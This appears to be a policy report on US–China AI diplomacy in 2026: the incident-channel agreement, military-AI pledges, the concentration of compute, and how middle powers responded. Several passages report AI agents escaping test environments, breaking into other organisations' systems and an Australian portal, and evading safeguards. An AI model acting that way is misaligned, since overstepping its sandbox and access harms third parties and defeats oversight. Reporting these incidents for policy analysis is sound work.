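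Chinese officials were careful with the term G2. When a reporter for an Indian news service asked whether the two countries were creating one, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they could "jointly shoulder our responsibilities as major countries" and that China would keep working for a multipolar world. Fortune (2025) reported the exchange and quoted the Chinese scholar Zhao Minghao saying that the new G2 did not mean "co-ruling the world". An analyst quoted in The Star's *'Not enthusiastic'* (2025) thought that India and Brazil would never accept the idea and that embracing it could harm China's relations with developing countries. In the same article, Yu Jie of Chatham House dismissed Trump's remark as rhetoric.

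The foreign minister, Wang Yi, formally rejected the idea of a G2 on 8 March 2026. He acknowledged that the two countries had great influence but said that the planet had more than 190 others, according to *Wang Yi* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. ThePrint reports that he also rejected the logic of co-governance by major powers. Premier Wen had said much the same to Obama in 2009, when he also argued that China was still a developing country. That argument would have sounded weak in 2026, but the concern about other countries remained.

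Beijing was much keener on the status that came with the label. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed that the US–China relationship was the most important in the world, according to Fudan University. Obama had avoided that phrase in 2009. Trump and Xi also adopted a Chinese-sounding formula, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House fact sheet of 17 May based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In November Xi based it on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and he had used "respect" to mean leaving China's core interests alone. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations also found that the two governments defined strategic stability differently.

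### From Beijing to Washington

After the Beijing summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When asked what kind, he said standard ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, Guo confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

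The emphasis on non-state actors suited both governments because neither had to give anything up. But Bessent also said that the United States could hold these talks only because it was ahead, and that it would put American practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world". Other countries would then live under rules they had not helped to write. China would not have agreed to American values either, so Bessent was describing American leadership with Chinese consent more than joint rule.

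Talks began in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue and placed them "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

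Trump was saying something different in public. On 24 September, the morning of his main talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) concluded that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

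The summit produced the only written agreement on AI so far. The White House published its version late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In them, the two governments establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", set a time for the next exchange, and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

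The American and Chinese texts differ on the name of the dialogue and the date of the next exchange. The White House version creates a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the administration said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese version has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and Chinese statements have continued to use "artificial intelligence". The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

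Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue on the technology must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China described the talks more warmly, calling them an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

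### Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that he expected the next summit to produce a US–China exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

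Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Pacific Rim economies. Trump then told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced a larger result. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he said more narrowly that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both versions. The first would require a person to take part whenever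 a drone chose a target, while the second would allow a commander to launch an attack and leave every later choice to software.

The Chinese account does not settle which version is right, because it does not mention the promise. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, the Xinhua report of the meeting, Xiong (2026) writes that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention weapons, guardrails or model testing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

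| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | SI Dialogue, next exchange by November | AI Dialogue, next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of practices | Not in the Xinhua report of Shenzhen |
| Military decisions | Bessent said humans would always be involved | Only a general call for human control |
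| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said both leaders wanted them | Not in the Xinhua report of Shenzhen |

Only the talks and the channel appear in texts that both governments published. The rest comes from what Trump and Bessent told audiences and interviewers. Xi may well have agreed with everything they described, since it all fits his public position. But an official in Beijing who wanted to ignore the military promise could say that China never announced it, whereas China did announce the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons.

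On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails with Xi, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His support for guardrails with China is compatible with his opposition to global regulation if he will accept modest bilateral arrangements but none that other governments help to write. His administration has also asked the G20 to leave AI alone.

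### What the agreement leaves out

The sentence on the incident channel does not define an incident. Neither Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nor Stan could find out what would trigger a call or what each side would have to tell the other. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The September texts do not make clear whether Washington would now have to tell Beijing about such a case, and they give Australia no right to be told by either government.

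Earlier superpower agreements were far more exact. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. The 1988 agreement on missile launches requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date and the areas of launch and impact. The comparison is a little unfair, because a missile launch is easier to define than an AI failure. Still, the US and Chinese governments could have listed a few plain cases, such as an AI system that attacks the other country's banks without orders.

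A list of incidents that must be reported would matter because each side has reasons to keep quiet. Suppose an American company's agent escapes its controls and breaks into a Chinese power company. A quick call from Washington could persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and not an attack. But it would also reveal what the agent can do, embarrass the company and amount to an admission of fault. Without a duty to report, Washington would probably call only when it expected Beijing to discover the intrusion anyway. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation, with no agreed way to check it.

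The texts also do not specify who would answer the call. The September talks took place within trade negotiations that Bessent and He lead, and neither man runs an agency that tests AI models. This arrangement gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but it also makes AI easy to bargain against tariffs and puts the channel at risk whenever trade talks break down. China has suspended a channel over a dispute before, when it halted military exchanges in 2010 because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

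The September texts do not limit the models either country may build or the computing power it may use, and they do not provide for inspections. Exchanging testing methods is appealing partly because it would not need inspections. Singer suggests that the two countries compare how they organise "red teams", groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave, but withhold specialist biological knowledge that could raise the danger and prompts that draw sensitive data out of models. His proposal would help both countries even if no others took part, which makes it a provision agreement and much easier to sustain than a limit on development.

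It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Neither the Xinhua report on Shenzhen nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session of experts. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military commitment would work.

### Taiwan and the fear of a private bargain

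Vague talks between two leaders worry other governments, which cannot tell what the two have traded. One commentator quoted by Fortune took Trump's G2 to mean that Europe no longer mattered, "let alone Japan or India". Taiwan has more at stake than any of them. It governs itself, but China claims it, and it depends on American weapons. It also makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it can hardly threaten to withhold them from the United States, which protects it.

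Trump discussed Taiwan at length with Xi in Beijing. According to a transcript published by Senate Democrats, he told reporters that Xi did not want "a fight for independence" and that the two had a very good understanding on Taiwan. The White House's list of results from the visit left Taiwan out, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. Trump has also called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China. In September, a package worth more than $14 billion was still waiting for a White House review, according to Heritage Foundation (2026). Other officials said Taiwan policy had not changed.

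Trump's remark departs from President Reagan's 1982 assurance to Taiwan that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. Obama went ahead with a sale in 2010 even though it damaged relations with Beijing. A president who wants to avoid offending Beijing can hold up a sale without cancelling it or announcing a concession. He can keep the papers from Congress, which cannot vote on a sale it has not received.

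The delay does not prove a bargain, because reviews can be slow for other reasons and nothing on the public record connects the arms package to the AI talks. China still has good reason to prolong the delay, and the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* predicted that it would try. The paper also urged Trump to base arms decisions on Taiwan's needs and American law and to keep them out of negotiations with Beijing.

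In Shenzhen Xi urged the American side to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwan independence, according to Xiong. Trump's statement was not a new concession. American presidents have said the same since the 1990s, and Beijing would prefer them to say that they oppose independence. Xi's phrase "keep doing" is more worrying for Taiwan, because it suggests that he was satisfied with what Washington was already doing, and its largest known step was withholding the weapons.

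### Crisis management between rivals

The AI agreement is crisis management at an early stage. Unlike a condominium, it imposes no terms on other states, and it imposes hardly any on the two signatories. The rest of the September package was similar. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw this as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), which is much more suspicious of China, had similarly described the Beijing summit as a way to manage tension without resolving the main conflicts.

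The two powers came closer to joint rule on Iran than on AI, because on Iran they told a third state what to do. In September both said that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons and that no country should charge a toll on international waterways, a reference to the Strait of Hormuz. But they did not promise to enforce these demands together, and China had its own reasons to want its oil shipments to resume.

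Two developments could move the AI talks towards a condominium. The first is a protocol against non-state actors, like the one Bessent described in May. If the two governments decided together who may obtain the strongest models, they would be deciding for every company and laboratory in the world that uses American or Chinese models. The second is a trade at another party's expense, such as American restraint over Taiwan in return for Chinese restraint over AI. Neither has happened, as far as the published record shows.

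Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, and he leaves office in January 2029.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two governments have yet to settle its future or complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. That plan would be the natural place to define an AI incident, but by early December neither government had announced that it would include a definition.

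## How concentrated AI is in the United States and China

Unlike the September agreement, a limit on frontier models would depend on what other countries do. Whether they could undermine it depends on what share of the world's chips, models and money is outside the United States and China, and on how fast AI capabilities spread.

### Computing power, models and money

The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, published the estimate in October 2026, using customs records and including the chips that China makes for itself. American companies control part of the remaining 18% or so. By Epoch AI's count of chip purchases, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and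 they run data centres on several continents.

China probably has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, though its figure is the least certain. A Federal Reserve note on AI spending (2026) treated Chinese data on computing clusters as a lower bound because China discloses little about them. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of compute based on an Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, which implies a Chinese share of about 9%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by the electricity it needs, puts the share at 11%.

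China cannot yet make up the difference with domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The count of models is less lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. The figures come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that set records, matter historically or attract many citations. A model with authors in two countries can count twice. Stanford used the list as of 12 February 2026, and the totals have since grown because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a later count by South Korea's science ministry of 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean models for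 2025.

"Notable" is a low bar for a model. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, was American from 2023 to the end of 2025. Its data list Google DeepMind's Gemini models as both American and British because the laboratory has its headquarters in London. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated compute behind the models on Epoch AI's list and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

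American companies also have far more money. Stanford put private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true ratio is lower. Brookings expects the five large American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

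### How far apart the two leaders are

The gap between the best American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. One test is Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena and the best Chinese model 1,464, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the Stanford index. The 39-point lead means the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. The scores differ by 2.7%, but this percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero.

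Harder tests usually show a larger gap. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then perhaps the strongest Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that independent measures showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI found that it was widening. Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025 show an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

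In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at some coding tasks. Nathan Lambert thought it had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months (Interconnects, *Kimi K3*). The blogger thezvi was less impressed because the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line (*On Kimi K3*). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at about 3%, the lowest on record.

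The gap between the best American and Chinese models has widened. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives the December scores on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, the best Chinese model had 47, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must complete on its own. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one.

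American policy may keep the gap between American and Chinese models wide. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and partly on renting American chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that better defences against distillation helped to delay the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the six months between its major releases to at least double if it loses its overseas compute. The American rule that threatens this access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

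The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so the two would prefer different kinds of limits. A cap on compute at present levels would preserve that lead, while a cap on how capable models may become would let China catch up.

### What other countries hold

Third states control several supplies without which neither power could build frontier models at the present pace.

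| Holder | What it supplies | Could it withhold the supply alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest circuits | Yes, but with a delayed effect |
| Taiwan | Almost all leading AI chips | Yes, but it depends on American protection |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory in AI chips | It could cause a shortage but not a halt |
| Japan | Chemicals, wafers and tools for chipmaking | It could cause a shortage after stocks ran out |
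| Gulf states | Energy, money and sites for data centres | No |
| Britain and France | Google DeepMind and Mistral | No |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the smallest features on a chip. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China, largely at Washington's request. Refusing American customers would be harder, because the machines contain American parts and US rules reach some foreign equipment made with American technology. Even then, chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have, at least until these needed parts and servicing.

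Taiwan could act much faster. One company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford, although it began production at an American site in 2025. Quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at that rate, the past year's chips would make up 60% of all the compute ever sold. Losing TSMC for a year would therefore do far more harm than losing uranium for a year would do to a nuclear power, whose warheads last for decades. Taiwan can hardly use this power against Washington, its protector. The threat is stronger against Beijing, since Epoch AI finds China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supplies, but it could also provoke an attack.

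AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes the rest. Losing this supply would hurt China most. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

Japan leads in the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography needs and makes many other chipmaking tools. It has already tried acting alone to use its position as a supplier for leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used. The chipmakers drew on their stocks and found other suppliers, and no factory stopped for long.

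The Gulf states offer energy, capital and space. Companies have announced a five-gigawatt data centre project in the United Arab Emirates and several of at least one gigawatt in Saudi Arabia, according to Europe 2031. But the chips inside would be mostly American and need American export licences. Builders could also go elsewhere. Epoch AI judged in April that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would slow the building of data centres but probably not derail it.

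Britain and France have AI laboratories but little that they could withhold from other countries. Britain's Google DeepMind belongs to an American company and uses its compute. Brookings notes that Mistral, the leading French developer, relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. Mistral's Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as an Anthropic model released more than six months earlier.

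Most of these governments can refuse China, and often do because Washington asks them to. No single government could refuse the United States without risking more than it gained. Several acting together could do more, but Brookings advises them against using their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

### How ability spreads

An outsider can download a strong model instead of building one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. On hacking tasks, the gap in June was four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute.

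Hardware still limits who can use open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. That is beyond the means of a private individual but well within those of a bank, a university or a small state. When Moonshot released the model in July, it planned to publish the weights within two weeks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

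*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by British and American testers of what the model could do for an attacker. In the first, Kimi K3 had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never gained full control, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In the second, it had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result probably exaggerates the danger to a real company. Still, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and anyone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards.

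Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, spreads ability more cheaply than building a new model from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for a Chinese one. A US official said that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited better engineering, algorithms and data. Small models have improved by other means too. According to Stanford, OLMo 3.1 Think, an American open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, does about as well on several tests, mainly because its makers selected the training data carefully.

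These methods help a country follow rather than lead. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a stronger model does, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But if the leaders agreed to stop, a follower could still catch up and might then try to go further.

Much of this diffusion starts in China, so Beijing's rules matter to those who use the technology elsewhere. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases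 or papers, and gives open-source exports a simplified licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Beijing could not have reversed what the exemption allows. The simplified licence matters more for a US–China agreement, because it would let officials delay or refuse the next release. They may rarely do so, since the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and open models have won Chinese companies users around the world.

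### The comparison with 1968

The United States and China hold about 82% of AI compute, a smaller share than the roughly 99% of nuclear warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union held when the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature. At that time the United States had about 29,000 warheads, the Soviet Union had about 9,000, and Britain, France and China had a few hundred between them.

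Advanced chips are a bottleneck for training a new frontier model, as bomb material was for building nuclear weapons. But a model trained on thousands of chips can run on a few dozen, so the bottleneck doesn't apply to using models that already exist.

The superpowers' governments also owned their warheads, whereas private companies build frontier AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, whose LongCat 2.0 was trained without Nvidia hardware. Washington could oversee most American frontier development by supervising three companies, while Beijing would have to supervise many more.

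Third states would also find AI harder to give up than nuclear weapons. Sweden could forgo the bomb without making its factories or hospitals any worse, but a government that renounced advanced AI would lose something its companies and public services expect to use every day.

### Going ahead without the others

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained in *Ruling the World* (2000) why states sometimes join arrangements that leave them worse off. Most theories of cooperation assume that a state can refuse and keep what it had before. Gruber argued that a few states may have "go-it-alone power", the ability to proceed without the others and thereby remove that option. In his account, Mexico sought a trade agreement with the United States partly because Canada already had one, which threatened to draw investment away from Mexico. Mexico would still have faced that threat if it had stayed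 out.

A third state might value the present situation at 5, joining a US–China arrangement on AI at 3, and being left outside one at 1. It would prefer that the two powers do nothing. Once they go ahead, it can only choose between 3 and 1, so it signs, even though it ends up 2 worse off than before. Its signature looks voluntary but is little evidence that it likes the terms.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. If Washington and Beijing jointly decided who could use frontier models, even governments that objected would have strong reasons to comply.

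Open weights weaken this power. If an excluded country can download a model a few months behind the best, staying out may be worth 3.5 to it instead of 1, and it will refuse to join. China's draft controls could therefore matter even to countries that buy nothing from China, because a slower flow of open models would make exclusion worse for them.

Gruber's argument also fits rules on access much better than a pause in development. The two powers can set terms for access to their own models without France's agreement, but a pause would not work if France then built the model itself.

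### What raises and lowers *p*

In the invented example, restraint was worth 5 − 8*p* to each power, where *p* was the chance of an outsider overtaking them, so restraint had no benefit once *p* reached 62.5%.

Present figures support the view that the two powers could hold *p* down. The 18% of compute outside the two countries is spread over many governments and companies, some of them American. Nearly all of it depends on TSMC's factories, and much of it on Nvidia's chips, which the US government can refuse to license. No laboratory outside the two countries has come close to the frontier without American hardware. The spending gap is so wide that only a large coalition could try to close it. Middle powers could run joint projects, but they would have to raise the money, divide the sites among themselves and obtain the chips under US scrutiny.

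The opposing argument is that outsiders could catch up if the United States and China agreed to stop, since outsiders look weak partly because the leaders keep advancing. An outsider with a tenth of the compute needed to match the frontier would have enough after about two and a half years if its supply grew at the world's current rate of 2.5 times a year, even if it learned nothing from open weights or distillation. Outsiders also have talent. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number overstates the outsiders' talent, since it includes people who were born elsewhere and now work in California. The same article argues that a coalition of such countries could still afford frontier training, at hundreds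 of millions of dollars a model, but that the opportunity may not last.

The two cases are compatible if *p* depends on how long the agreement lasts. A pause of several months would probably be safe from outsiders, because the best of them are further behind than that. Over several years, *p* could exceed 62.5% unless someone also limited the outsiders' supply of chips. To do that, Washington and Beijing would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to restrict sales to other customers for as long as the pause lasted. American law and protection could secure much of that help, but the four would be giving up business for an agreement between two other countries, and could reasonably ask for a say in its terms.

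## How other states have responded to US and Chinese dominance in AI

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limit to AI that other countries could support or undermine. Since 2025 the problem for those countries has instead been that they depend on models and chips that others control, while the two powers increasingly want them to choose a camp. Governments have responded by pooling resources, regulating AI companies, joining a camp, or working through the UN, and many have tried several of these at once.

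### Carney's third path

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known case for middle powers acting together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that the old rules-based order is not coming back and that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons (*Davos 2026*, Carney 2026). He argued that middle powers that bargain alone with a hegemon accept what they are offered and end up competing with each other "to be the most accommodating". He wanted them to combine instead, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the giant cloud companies, the largest of which are American.

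Carney called for "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different subjects, such as a buyers' club for critical minerals and a group of like-minded democracies for AI. Members would not have to agree on everything, but trades across subjects would be harder. For example, a country that wanted to exchange its minerals for assured access to American models would have to link two subjects handled by separate coalitions.

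He also conceded that great powers "can afford for now to go it alone", which is close to Lloyd Gruber's explanation of why weaker states join arrangements they dislike. Canada was not breaking with either power, and days before the speech it had concluded a new strategic partnership with China.

### The June withdrawal

Five months later, US export controls gave other governments a concrete reason to worry. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even Anthropic's non-American employees, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It was reportedly issued because researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and most users regained access the next day.

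The order was probably not an attempt to coerce anyone, since American customers lost the models too. But it made no exception for allies, and Washington could cut off and restore access without any other government's agreement. Businesses in Toronto or Lyon that relied on the models lost them for 19 days, and a coercive cut-off would have looked much the same at first.

Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, thought it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He objected to Washington deciding alone. The G7 leaders met that same week, and iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they were working on a scheme for "trusted partners". Such a scheme could spare allies a repeat of what happened in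 June, but Washington would presumably still choose the partners.

### Building together and calling for control

Some governments want their own AI models. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026, and intended it to be the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world. *Frontier AI Initiative*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, supported the plan and listed what it would need, including a clear mission, shared resources, strong security and leaders who understood both the technology and the politics. Governments that each want jobs and laboratories at home may struggle to agree on these requirements.

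Canada and Germany have formed an AI alliance (Hogg, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, 2026). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented it at a conference in September. In November he went to Berlin to discuss AI sovereignty and cooperation with European partners, according to *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026). *Canada's AI Playbook* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) explains that Canada has given up on a comprehensive AI law and is instead pursuing its own computing capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues.

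These efforts have produced agreements and plans but no frontier model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere as borderline cases. Californian law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations, and by published estimates neither company had trained a model with that many by the end of July.

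On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its supporters wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international body to oversee them, citing AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. At its launch, the call had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the EU members Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, it had the support of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

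Støre had explained his motive a few days earlier, after a researcher at Anthropic warned publicly about the speed of development. He told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). His complaint was about companies and their technology, and would have applied equally to Norwegian companies. Three days after the call, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

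Macron then approached the companies directly. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, the signatories call for advanced AI to be safe and "widely available to all". Canada and other governments signed it (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, which promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The group has a point, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation.

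### Regulating from outside

The EU has the strongest legal powers over AI of any government outside the United States and China. Its 2024 AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models that carry "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

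Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could not act until a company released its model, even though these intrusions happened during tests.

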